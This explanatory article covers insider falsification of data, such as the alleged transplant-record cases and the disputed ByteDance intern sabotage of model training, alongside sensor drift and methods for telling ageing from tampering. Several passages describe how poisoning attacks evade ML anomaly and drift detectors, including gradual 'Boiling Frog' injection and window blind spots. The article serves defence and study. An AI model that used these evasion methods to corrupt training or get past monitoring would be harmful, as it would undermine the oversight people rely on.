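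A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1 scores 15. If a doctor falsely records two dialysis sessions, the formula uses a creatinine of 4 instead and the score rises to 28, although every blood test is genuine. The false entry moves this patient ahead of sicker people but doesn't change the formula, so the next patient's score is still correct. A learned model trained on the false record could carry the error over to other patients.

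In 2012 the German public learned that some doctors had falsified patient data to move patients up the transplant waiting list. Many people blamed the scandal for a fall in organ donations. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* questions this explanation, because surveys showed that support for donation stayed high and the number of people with donor cards almost doubled in a decade.

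US prosecutors allege the opposite manipulation at a Houston hospital. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, a senior transplant surgeon entered false information that made his own patients ineligible for donor livers, some of them for months, without the knowledge of the patients or other members of their care team. Law&Crime, a legal news site, reports that one entry listed a 300-pound toddler as the required donor. If that is right, comparing weight with age would have caught it.

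The surgeon's lawyer maintains that all of the surgeon's actions were lawful and in good faith, and prosecutors have given no motive, according to The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records*. The hospital closed its liver and kidney transplant programme after the accusations became public in April 2024 and reopened it a year later. Parker, Saavedra and Martinez (2026) report in *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* that the charges were still pending in August 2026. The alleged entries took effect through eligibility criteria, and the charges do not involve a machine-learning model.

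Weaver (2026), in *Florida doctor, staff members convicted of falsifying clinical trials*, reports that a doctor and several employees of a Florida research centre were convicted in November 2026 of falsifying data in trials of new drugs. The people who recorded the data altered it. No machine learning model was involved, but a model later trained on such data would learn from the false results.

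### Insiders who disrupted training

The best-known case inside an AI company is that of Tian Keyu, a former intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tian and ByteDance agree that he interfered with a colleague's work in 2024, but they dispute nearly all the other details.

ByteDance says an intern tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated computing resources. It dismissed him in August and sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company says he disrupted a research project but did not affect its official products.

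In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking computing time and shutting down other people's programs. Tian said he had a chatbot write a program that stopped or stalled this intern's jobs, and that he used it about five times in ten days. He denied poisoning anything. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares his account with that of his former colleagues.

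Several former colleagues, writing under their own names, allege that the sabotage began in March 2024 and lasted until the end of July. They point out that its first target, an image-generation project called LlamaGen, used fewer than a hundred processors, which makes it an unlikely target for a protest against someone hoarding processors. They say the main target then became Goku, a much larger video project.

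*AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, lists the reported methods of insider alteration. One change made training increase errors instead of reducing them. Another doubled the size of each adjustment while the logs still showed normal values. A third set the order of the training data by the current time, so each run differed and engineers could not reproduce a failure.

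Most of these changes affected the training process, not the data. The exception is an allegation that Tian added noise to a text encoder, a separate model that turned captions into numbers for LlamaGen to learn from. The team kept those numbers in a shared folder, according to 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026). A noisy encoder would in effect alter the training inputs by pairing correct images with garbled descriptions.

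Banerjee and Aarne consider noise in a model's own parameters easy to detect, because the model's error jumps above that of saved copies. A team that monitors only the model in training could still miss noise in a helper model. All of this technical detail comes from one side, and Tian had not publicly responded to it by mid-October 2026.

The colleagues said they made the discovery partly by luck. On 30 July 2024 they were investigating another failure when they noticed that someone had altered the data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the next day they found suspicious scripts in Tian's directory. A court later ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026.

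Another engineer, in Beijing, received a prison sentence for much cruder interference. According to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, his company had moved his department to new servers and told its staff that they no longer had permission to use the old ones, but his old password still worked. On 3 September 2024 he logged in, failed to find his own department's folder, and entered a command to delete another department's files.

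The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes, including models that generate three-dimensional objects from text, and their training data. In June 2026, an appeal court upheld the engineer's sentence of five years and ten months. He only marginally fits the definition of an insider, because he had lost his authorisation but still had the means of access. The deletion halted the department's projects, so nobody could overlook it. If someone had deleted 5% of the files, all showing the same kind of object, the engineers might have trained on the remainder without noticing.

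### Police records and field data

Predictive policing comes closer than the previous cases to a finished predictive service that learned from falsified records. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, a 2019 law review article, Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford studied thirteen US jurisdictions that had used or developed crime-forecasting systems while under investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. They found that data from the period of misconduct was available to the forecasting system in nine of the jurisdictions, and concluded that in Chicago this data went directly into the system.

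The article's "dirty data" includes deliberately manipulated crime figures, which are insider alteration. It also includes records of real arrests that officers made for biased or unlawful reasons, and these records may accurately describe what the officers did. The study did not retrain any system without the suspect records, so it cannot show how many forecasts the falsified records changed.

For *Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. They found that 92% had experienced what they call a data cascade, in which an early data problem causes further problems downstream. Conflicting incentives were among the causes. A health worker who has to collect data for someone else's model on top of a full day's work has little reason to do it carefully.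 The same pressure can lead a worker to invent entries, which is insider alteration rather than carelessness.

### Are insiders more dangerous than outsiders?

One argument for considering insiders a greater threat than outsiders is that they can reach data outsiders cannot and know how the organisation checks it. Their colleagues also trust them and so do not examine their work closely. An insider should therefore find it easier to make a harmful change, and the change should survive for longer.

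Whether an attacker needs inside access depends on the data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers of large language models take much of their initial training text from public sources, where anyone can plant something. One outsider could write the 250 poisoned documents used in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Later training, which teaches a model how to answer, uses mostly private data, so an attacker generally needs someone inside. Spam filters are exposed to outsiders because strangers write the messages and supply many of the labels. By contrast, hardly anyone except staff can enter anything in a hospital's transplant records.

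Knowing how data is checked gives insiders a large advantage. Outsiders who plant text in public sources cannot tell whether it will survive the developer's filters, an approach that Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray". An insider can read the filtering program and write examples that pass it. If the insider can also see the whole dataset and choose which examples to corrupt, the worst-case error floor is roughly twice as high. Few insiders can see the whole dataset. A data engineer may be able to, but an annotator often sees only the next photograph.

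Trust seems to have mattered in both of the disputed cases above. The Houston indictment alleges that false entries went unnoticed by colleagues who were treating the same patients, and Tian's former colleagues say he attended the meetings where they tried to work out what was going wrong. An organisation cannot simply withdraw this trust, because someone has to enter the data.

So the argument holds for one insider compared with one outsider, at least where data is private. But insiders may not do more harm overall, because there are far fewer of them. If fifty people can alter a dataset, and each has a one in a thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%. A large email service, by contrast, faces attempts by spammers every day.

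Insiders are also easier to trace because their names, contracts and accounts are on record. Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders, but they note that American computer-fraud law remains untested against employees who corrupt a model through access they were entitled to use. They rate insider attacks on advanced AI systems as moderately likely and attacks by states as the most likely, although the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Traceability does little against people who record false data, because a login record shows who entered a pressure reading but not whether the reading was real.

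The public record seems to contain no proven example of an insider who quietly altered the training data of a working predictive service and changed its predictions. Such attacks may be rare, or they may go undetected, since an ordinary test set does not reveal a backdoor and an invented reading near the average looks like any other. Companies that find one also have little reason to publicise it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that insiders seldom wreck training data in obvious ways, but much weaker evidence that they seldom make subtle changes.

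Insiders are a more serious concern than outsiders for hospital records or a private set of training examples, because few other people could alter the data. A spam filter is different because it learns from whatever strangers send, so outsiders deserve attention first.

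## Ageing sensors and devices

Data can also be wrong without anyone having altered it, because the devices that record it wear out. This wear often causes sensor drift, a change over time in the reading a sensor gives for the same physical input. Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026), in *Machines that know they are aging*, point out that batteries, sensors, processors and memory all deteriorate, while the AI software that depends on them typically runs as if they were still in their original condition.

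Much of the research on sensor drift uses electronic noses, which combine an array of gas sensors with a model that recognises gases from the pattern of readings. According to *Autonomous Hazardous Gas Detection Systems*, a 2025 review, ageing and contamination can make such a model obsolete within months.

### How devices age

A metal-oxide gas sensor contains a heated layer whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) describes two main ways the layer changes. Its surface slowly reorganises, and gases from earlier measurements or other contaminants bind to it, sometimes permanently. The second process is called poisoning, but it is unrelated to data poisoning. Temperature and humidity also affect the readings, but those effects can pass when conditions return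 to normal.

For *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (2025), Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch measured the same three substances with a 62-sensor electronic nose for a year. Before each sample, they recorded every sensor's baseline, which is its resistance in clean air. The baseline's standard deviation was about 1% of its average within a day, but between 26% and 41% over the year, depending on the sensor. Ageing and poisoning probably caused most of this variation, because the researchers controlled the air supply and humidity. The chamber's temperature still ranged from 38 to 43 °C, which probably caused some of the rest.

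Cameras age too. Lenses get scratched or hazy, the dyes in colour filters fade, and individual pixels fail. A simple formula covers several of these changes:

reading = g × input + b + noise

Here g is the sensor's sensitivity and b is its offset. Ageing can change either, increase the noise, or cause faults that the formula leaves out.

| Change | Effect on the data | Example in a gas sensor | Example in a camera |
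|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted offset | Every reading is too high or too low by the same amount | Resistance in clean air creeps upwards | Damaged pixels make black areas look grey |
| Lost sensitivity | The same difference in input produces a smaller difference in the readings | Contaminants cover part of the surface | A dirty lens lets less light through |
| Added noise | Repeated readings of the same input vary more | A worn electrical contact makes the signal flicker | Dim pictures become grainier |
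| Slower response | The reading lags behind the input | The sensor takes longer to react to gas and to recover | A worn focus motor leaves pictures blurred |
| Dead elements | Part of the device gives a constant value or none | A broken heater disables one sensor in the array | A pixel stays black in every picture |

Different faults can look the same in the data. Suppose a new gas sensor takes 10 seconds to cover 63% of the distance to its final reading, while an old one takes 20 seconds. If the software records each reading after 20 seconds, the new sensor has reached 86% of its final value and the old one only 63%. The old sensor seems to have lost sensitivity, but waiting longer would fix the problem.

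### Sensor drift, concept drift and a changing mix of inputs

Suppose a camera photographs apples on a packing line and a model sorts the ripe ones from the unripe. Sensor drift occurs if the lens yellows and makes green apples look riper. Concept drift occurs if supermarkets begin accepting greener apples as ripe, because the correct answer for the same apple has changed. If the autumn harvest brings more apples of a naturally green variety, only the mix of inputs has changed.

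Sensor drift, concept drift and a change in the mix of apples can all increase the model's errors, but they need different remedies. Cleaning the lens helps only with sensor drift. After concept drift, the builder has to relabel or discard old photographs. After sensor drift, the old labels are still correct, but the old photographs look different from those the camera takes now. A change in the mix may only require more examples of the green variety.

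Researchers do not use these terms consistently. In *What changes after deployment?*, a survey of models that learn on very small devices, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) class a pressure sensor's measurement drift as concept drift. This makes sense from the model's side, because a change in either the device or the world can alter the relation between the recorded reading and the correct answer. Someone who has only readings and labels cannot tell which of the two changed.

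The field's best-known collection of ageing data, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), contains both sensor drift and a change in the mix of gases measured. Alexander Vergara and colleagues at the University of California San Diego took 13,910 measurements of six gases with the same 16 sensors over 36 months and grouped them chronologically into ten batches.

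*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) lists how many measurements of each gas every batch contains. The first batch has 74 measurements of toluene, a solvent, the second has 5, and the next three, covering months 11 to 16, have none. Toluene returns in the sixth batch, covering months 17 to 20, and makes up a fifth of its measurements. If a model is trained on the first five batches and tested on the sixth, the sensors are older and toluene is much more common, and the overall error rate does not show how much each change contributes.

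### How an offset becomes an error

Suppose a gas sensor has to distinguish clean air from a leak, and the two are equally common. When the sensor is new, its readings average 0 in clean air and 2 during a leak. In both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 1, halfway between the averages. Each average is one standard deviation from the threshold, so 15.9% of readings fall on the wrong side.

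If ageing adds 0.5 to every reading, the averages become 0.5 and 2.5, but the threshold is still 1. Clean air now sets off the alarm 30.9% of the time and the sensor misses 6.7% of leaks, for an overall error of 18.8%. With an offset of 1, half of the clean-air readings cause false alarms and the sensor misses 2.3% of leaks, for an overall error of 26.1%. The second half-unit of drift adds more than twice as much error as the first. If the readings had drifted down by 1 instead, the overall error would be the same, but the sensor would miss half of all leaks.

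If every device has aged by the same amount, retraining on new labelled readings solves the problem. These readings average 1 and 3, so the threshold moves to 2 and the error returns to 15.9%. The two averages are as far apart as before, so the offset has not destroyed any information. However, the retrained model depends on the sensors being old. If a technician replaces one with a new sensor, the error on its readings is 26.1%, this time mostly from missed leaks.

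A fleet of mixed ages is harder to correct for. If half the devices are new and half have an offset of 1, the best single threshold is 1.5. That is half a unit too high for the new devices and half a unit too low for the old ones, so both groups have an error of 18.8%. Collecting more readings from the same fleet does not reduce this error. Including the device's identity or age with each reading would let the model learn a separate threshold for each group and bring the error back to 15.9%.

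Other kinds of ageing respond differently to retraining:

| State of the devices | Error with the old threshold | Error with the best new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All new | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All offset by 0.5 | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| All offset by 1 | 26.1% | 15.9% |
| Half new, half offset by 1 | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Sensitivity halved, noise unchanged | 32.9% | 30.9% |
| Noise increased by half | 25.2% | 25.2% |

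When sensitivity halves, the averages move to 0 and 1, and the two bell curves overlap so much more that no threshold can separate them well. Extra noise has a similar effect, although the old threshold is still the best one in that case. In both cases the readings contain less information about the gas, so the owner has to repair or replace the sensor, or average several readings if the noise varies independently between them.

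### What the gas-sensor datasets show

In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles*, Vergara, Vembu and colleagues (2012) collected their data to test a correction for drift. Their method is an ensemble, which trains models on data from different periods and combines their answers, giving each model a weight.

The six gases are easy to tell apart if the sensors have no time to age. With the settings listed by the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a classifier reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy within each of the first nine batches. These figures come from ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine.

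Many later researchers applied random splits of this kind to all 36 months at once. Measurements from the same month then appear in both the training and the test data, so the model is trained on data from sensors of every age. In real use, an electronic nose can be trained only on measurements made before the ones it has to analyse.

Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, measured how much this matters. They trained models on the first five batches, which run to month 16, and tested them on the last five. They also ran ten-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset for comparison. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

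| Method | Random ten-fold split | Trained on months 1–16, tested on months 17–36 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Vergara's ensemble | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Schaller's method | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The first four are standard types of classifier. Schaller's method automatically tries many model types and settings and combines the best. Its score fell far less than the others', but 0.76 would still be poor for a gas alarm.

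The table is strong evidence against random splits, but it does not prove that drift corrections generally fail. The comparison included only one established correction for this dataset, Vergara's ensemble, and Schaller and colleagues left out methods that correct the readings before classification. The test also put the ensemble at a disadvantage, because it is meant to receive newly labelled batches as the sensors age but received none after month 16.

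The missing toluene also made the test harder. Toluene makes up 2.2% of the training measurements and 17.1% of the test measurements, based on counts from Fonollosa and colleagues. All 79 toluene training examples date from the first ten months, so no model was trained on an older sensor's response to it. Even so, the standard classifiers' performance dropped by more than toluene's 17% share of the test could explain.

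A more serious criticism concerns a different dataset, which Vergara and other colleagues published in 2013 and which is easy to confuse with the first. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel over 16 months. Dennler and colleagues found from the recording times that the experimenters had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors drifted between blocks, so each gas had its own baseline, and a model could identify the gas from that baseline instead of from the sensors' response to it.

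To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on only the first tenth of a second of each recording. The gas was not released until 20 seconds in, so accuracy should have been at chance, about 10%, but it was 94.3%. Subtracting each sensor's starting value, a standard correction, removed the effect at the start of the recording. Accuracy was clearly above chance again by 5 seconds into the recording, because the short-term drift within a recording also differed between blocks.

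Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases measured close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most and subtracted the starting values. Accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas was released, then rose to slightly above 60%. It may have been this modest partly because the chosen sensors were slightly to the side of the gas stream. They identified at least 17 publications that had used the dataset to test gas recognition and probably reported inflated accuracy.

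This criticism does not directly apply to the 2012 dataset, for which Fonollosa and colleagues report that the gases entered the chamber in random order. However, outsiders cannot run the same test on it because, as Wörner and colleagues note, it contains only values calculated from the recordings, not the recordings themselves. Dennler and colleagues could find the fault in the 2013 dataset because its creators had published the raw data with exact times. One of those creators, Jordi Fonollosa, helped write the critique.

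### Adapting a model without labels

Labelling readings from an ageing gas sensor is laborious because someone has to expose the sensor to known gases repeatedly. Many researchers therefore try to correct drift using only unlabelled readings.

In the leak alarm example, when leak and no-leak readings are equally common, the average of all readings on a new device is 1, which is also the best threshold. If drift raises every reading by 1, the average and the best threshold both rise to 2. A program that keeps the threshold at the average would therefore follow the drift exactly, without knowing which readings came from leaks.

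The method fails when the mix of inputs changes. If the sensor has not aged but leaks now account for 90% of the readings, the average rises to 1.8, and the program moves the threshold there as if the sensor had drifted. The error rises from 15.9% to 38.2% because the alarm now misses 42% of leaks. The program cannot distinguish drift from a change in the mix using unlabelled readings alone, unless it is built on some assumption about the mix or the form of the drift.

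In *Drift-Robust Lightweight Deep Learning on Open Gas Sensor Benchmarks*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation with and without labels on the 2012 dataset. They trained a small neural network on the first batch, and it correctly identified about 93% of that batch's held-out measurements. For each later batch, they used earlier measurements to adapt the network and tested it on the final 30%.

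Without adaptation, average accuracy over the nine later batches was 38.7%. It was 37.5% when the network trained further on its own confident predictions instead of correct labels. With correct labels for 5%, 10% and 20% of each batch, accuracy was 39.5%, 42.2% and 47.9%. An existing correction method reached 49.5% with the same 20% of labels. Results varied widely, and five repetitions were too few for the gain from labels to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

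Self-labelling probably failed because the network was already wrong more often than right. Selecting only confident predictions does not solve this, since an offset can push a reading so far into the wrong class that the model misclassifies it with high confidence. The same feedback loop affects spam filters, but here a worn sensor starts it.

Kim and colleagues may have made matters worse by subtracting each sensor's median within every batch to remove slow drift. The subtraction resembles the moving threshold in the leak example, and the mix of gases in the 2012 dataset changes greatly from batch to batch.

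Regularly adding labelled data helped much more. When the researchers trained the network on all earlier batches instead of only the first, its accuracy on the next batch averaged 89.0% without any special correction. Accuracy fell to 77% on the last batch, which came six months after the previous one. Adding labels from part of the new batch raised the average to 97.3%.

Dong, Li and Yajima (2026) report better results without labels in *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing*. Their network updates itself after every reading by treating its strongest output as the correct answer. They trained it on the first 10 of 50 stages and let it adapt through the other 40, under simulated gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and abrupt change. It kept the highest accuracy of the four versions they compared, one of which was a larger network without the part that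 adapts to changing readings.

Each of the 50 stages contained exactly one sample of each of five gases, so the mix of inputs never changed. This is the easiest condition for adaptation without labels. Dong and colleagues' method also outperformed Vergara's ensemble and two other methods on the 2012 dataset, but they compared each method on the gas it recognised best. The comparison therefore does not measure how well the methods recognise the difficult gases, which a gas alarm also has to do.

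Corrections of this kind work better for smooth changes than for sudden ones. *PEDOT:PSS for Printed Flexible Sensors*, a 2026 review of sensors made from a conducting plastic, cites an adaptive method that extended the useful life of a gas-sensor array by four to ten months. It also warns that if a sensor cracks or an electrode loses contact, the same methods can correct for the sudden jump and return a plausible but wrong value. This hides the most visible sign that the device needs repair.

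### When the processor ages

Processors also age, but their faults corrupt the computation rather than the data. Years of electrical stress make a chip's transistors, which are tiny electronic switches, switch more slowly. A clock sets how long each step may take, and if a worn circuit has not finished when the next step begins, the chip passes on a wrong value. The model's prediction can then be wrong even if the input photograph and the stored parameters are correct.

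In *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026) simulated a chip built to run a four-layer neural network that reads handwritten digits. They tested it on 500 images at 21 levels of ageing, from 0% for a new chip to 100% for the worst case. The percentage is the share of time the transistors are under stress, not the share of the chip's lifetime that has passed.

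At 0.8 volts, accuracy changed little at first, then dropped by 30% at an ageing level of 30% and by up to 70% at a level of 35%. At 0.6 volts, where slower transistors cause more delay, it fell by about half at a level of only 20%. The drop was sudden because errors accumulated from layer to layer and because late results often corrupted the leading digits of a number, which affect its value most.

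The simulated chip ran at the fastest speed a new one could sustain, without the safety margin designers normally leave, so these figures do not predict how an ordinary phone or server will age. At 0.8 volts, a small margin prevented most of the damage. When the researchers lengthened each clock cycle by less than 3%, from 0.185 to 0.190 billionths of a second, accuracy stayed stable until almost the end of the chip's life.

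Training can also make a network more tolerant of small errors in its own calculations. Sarmadi and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the values passed between layers during training. At 0.8 volts and an ageing level of 45%, this improved accuracy by around 52 percentage points. Cleaner training images would not have had this effect, because the errors arose in the calculations.

An engineer can tell whether an error comes from the sensor or the processor by running the same stored input on a new chip. If the answer becomes correct, the old processor was at fault. A new chip won't correct a sensor fault, such as the tint in a photograph taken through a yellowed lens, because the fault is already in the stored input.

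## Telling ageing from tampering

A pressure sensor that reads slightly higher every month may be wearing out, or someone may be editing its readings. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, gives a rule of thumb for telling which. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. "Drift" here means any change in the statistics of a system's inputs, whether it comes from the device or the world. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, summarised the rule as a way to tell drift from poisoning but left out "more likely", an important qualification.

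### The rule's premises

The rule assumes that natural change is slow and that attackers want large effects quickly. The second assumption comes with a hedge, since NSA writes only that attackers "often" want this. Both are easy to test on a water pipe with a true pressure of 5.0 bar:

| Case | What the record shows | Rule's answer | Real cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow ageing | Readings creep from 5.0 to 5.5 bar over a year | Drift | Drift |
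| Sudden device failure | Readings fall to 0 when a wire breaks | Attack | Broken wire |
| Crude tampering | An employee adds 0.5 bar to every reading from Monday | Attack | Attack |
| Patient tampering | An employee adds another 0.01 bar each week | Drift | Attack |

Sudden failure contradicts the first assumption. A data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which NSA lists as a cause of drift, also contradicts it, because the switch multiplies every distance by 1.6 overnight. Slow ageing can have sudden effects too, as in the processor that Sarmadi and colleagues simulated. Gradual drift also looks like a jump if nobody checks the readings for six months.

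Gradual tampering contradicts the second assumption. An employee who wants the pressure figures to look good for years has no reason to change them dramatically. The field worker who copies last week's values causes no visible change, so the rule does not apply.

How often each cause occurs also matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 sensors. In one year 200 drift noticeably and 30 fail suddenly, while employees alter the readings of two abruptly and one gradually. Tampering then explains 2 of the 32 abrupt changes (6%) and 1 of the 201 gradual ones (0.5%). An abrupt change is about twelve times as likely to be tampering as a gradual one, but 94% of abrupt changes are still device failures. These numbers are invented, but devices surely break more often than staff cheat in most organisations. The rule can help a company decide what to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone.

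### Two identical streams

Imagine two pipes, each at 5.0 bar. The sensor on pipe A is ageing, and its readings rise by 0.01 bar a week. The sensor on pipe B works correctly, but an insider has written a program that adds an offset to its readings before the database stores them, and the offset grows by 0.01 bar a week. Because the program alters genuine readings, B's record keeps its natural noise and daily rise and fall. Suppose the two records are identical.

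Any test that uses only the record, from a simple formula to a huge neural network, has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the pipes. A longer record does not help if the insider keeps altering the readings.

Real records never match exactly, because noise differs from one sensor to the next. But if the noise follows the same statistical pattern in both, a test that flags 80% of tampered records also flags 80% of aged ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

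odds of tampering after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | tampering) / P(record | ageing)

For a perfect imitation the fraction is 1, so the record leaves the odds where they were.

Most insiders would imitate ageing imperfectly. They might add a constant amount to the readings when sensors of that model also lose sensitivity as they age, and a test on the record could detect the difference. A careful insider could still pass such a test, so a clean result does not rule out tampering.

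### Evidence from outside the stream

A bench test easily distinguishes the two pipes. After a year, a technician removes both sensors and applies exactly 5.0 bar to each. A reads 5.5 and B reads 5.0, so B's error must arise between the sensor and the database, although it could still be an innocent programming mistake. If the insider had instead altered the calibration settings inside the sensor, the test would show that the device was faulty, but not who or what made it so.

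A second device on the same pipe rules out a real rise in pressure. It can also expose editing if the technician reads 5.0 on its display while the database stores 5.5. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a study of attacks on network monitoring, similarly assumes that an attacker will not falsify a router's traffic reports, because reports from neighbouring sites could contradict them.

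Maintenance records help when someone has replaced a part. If the error disappears on the day a new sensor goes in, the old sensor was probably at fault, but if it continues unchanged, the cause is probably something else. Edit logs can identify the account that changed a value, although an administrator may be able to delete the entry.

An error that benefits the company is only weak evidence of tampering when it comes from a single sensor. Suppose the company gains from pressure readings that are too high, and that an ageing sensor is as likely to err upwards as downwards. An error caused by ageing then favours the company half the time, while one introduced by a self-interested insider nearly always does. An upward error therefore only about doubles the odds of tampering. If ten sensors aged independently and all erred upwards, the odds would rise by a factor of about a thousand. But sensors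 of the same model often age in the same direction, and then the other nine add very little evidence.

Outside evidence can also point to a natural cause. Halstead and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Repairing Concept Drift Adaptation in Data Stream Classification*, found that the adjustments their air-quality model made to itself closely matched changes in the weather, which an insider could not have caused.

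### Boiling the frog

Retraining a system on recent data helps a patient attacker, because it changes what the system treats as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using traffic data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. Their detector used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how traffic on different links varies together. The detector learned these patterns from one week of measurements, taken every five minutes, and raised an alarm the following week if traffic differed too much from them.

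The simulated attacker wanted to flood a target with traffic without triggering the alarm. During the training week, the attacker sent irregular extra traffic along the same route so that the detector would learn to treat large swings as normal. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data, and 24% when the extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%.

The researchers also tried a slower method, which they named "Boiling Frog" after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. The attacker raised the volume by 5% each week. After three weeks, the detector missed half of the floods.

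The researchers removed everything the detector flagged before they retrained it, which gave some protection. But each week's detector had learned from the previous week's traffic, which already included some of the attacker's. For example, a simpler detector that discards anything more than 10% above last week's average would never discard traffic that rises 5% a week, even though that traffic would be 63% above its starting point after ten weeks. Comparing every week with the first would trigger an alarm in the second week of the rise, but it would also trigger one for any sensor whose readings had risen by the same amount through ageing.

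In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein and colleagues built a more robust version of an existing detector. The original looks for the patterns with the greatest variance, which a few extreme values can distort. The new one measures spread around the median, which extreme values barely move. Poisoning had little effect on it, and it worked almost as well as the original on clean data. This is good evidence that a system can resist occasional bursts of false data, but not that it can resist an insider who shifts every reading from a sensor, because that shifts the median too.

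NSA recommends regular retraining on the latest data to counter drift. This is sensible for ageing devices, but the Boiling Frog attack exploits regular retraining. In the same guidance, NSA asks organisations to verify new data each time they add it to a model. Regular retraining is risky without that step.

### Drift detectors under attack

Some systems retrain only when a program called a drift detector signals a change, for example because the model has started to make more mistakes. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes two ways to attack such systems. An attacker can fake a change while the real data is stable, so that the system retrains on false data. During a real change, the attacker can add examples that contradict it, so that the system adapts more slowly.

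The researchers tested five established detectors on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million examples each. Half were artificial, and half came from sources such as physics experiments and networked sensors. In one attack, they gave wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5% to 25% of the examples. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 batches of 250 artificial examples, each batch forming a coherent but false pattern.

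All five detectors worked tolerably well when 5% or 10% of labels were wrong. At higher rates, the models that used them often came close to random guessing. The coherent batches did more harm and eventually pushed performance below random guessing with all five detectors. This effect is surprisingly large, since even 100 batches make up at most about 2.5% of a stream. It probably occurs because a drift signal makes the system replace its whole model with one trained on the most recent examples.

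Korycki and Krawczyk also built their own detector, a neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. It limits the influence of extreme examples and has a built-in model of noise. Its performance did not drop sharply on any stream, even with 25% of the labels wrong.

The detector does not identify intent, though. It would resist the same random label errors equally well if careless annotators had made them. Its design also assumes that attacks come in occasional episodes and affect a small share of the data, while real drift becomes steadily more common. An attacker who patiently tampers with a single sensor violates both assumptions.

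Drift can escape detection altogether. Many detectors compare two stretches of data, called windows. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies exactly which changes a given pair of windows will miss. For example, if both windows slide along the stream and each is a week long, the detector misses any pattern that repeats weekly, because each window always contains one full cycle.

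The researchers built artificial streams of 1,000 examples around these blind spots and ran each test 500 times. The results matched the theory with one exception. The detector missed one repeating pattern when it compared new data with the first 100 examples, but detected it easily when it used the first 150. Combining detectors with different blind spots therefore makes tampering harder to hide.

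A detector's blind spot can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in pressure data from a water network, where demand changes at weekends. Their detector reacted to the weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly to the leak when it used one-week windows. But an insider who knew the window length could hide changes in the weekly cycle, and the detector could not show whether a change it found came from a leak, a worn sensor or an edited file.

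### What each mistake costs

Suppose the engineers in charge of the leak alarm described earlier, which sounds above a threshold of 1, notice that all its stored readings have risen by 1. If the sensor has aged, the live readings have risen too. If an insider has edited only the stored copies, the live readings are the same as before. The error rates, assuming correct labels, are:

| Real cause | Keep the threshold at 1 | Retrain, moving the threshold to 2 |
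|---|---|---|
| The sensor has aged | 26.1%, mostly false alarms | 15.9% |
| An insider edited the stored readings | 15.9% | 26.1%, mostly missed leaks |

If the engineers retrain the model on readings the insider has altered, the alarm will miss half of all leaks. If the device really has aged and they don't retrain, the overall error is the same, but it consists of false alarms. A missed gas leak is usually worse than a false alarm, so the engineers should want strong evidence of ageing before they retrain.

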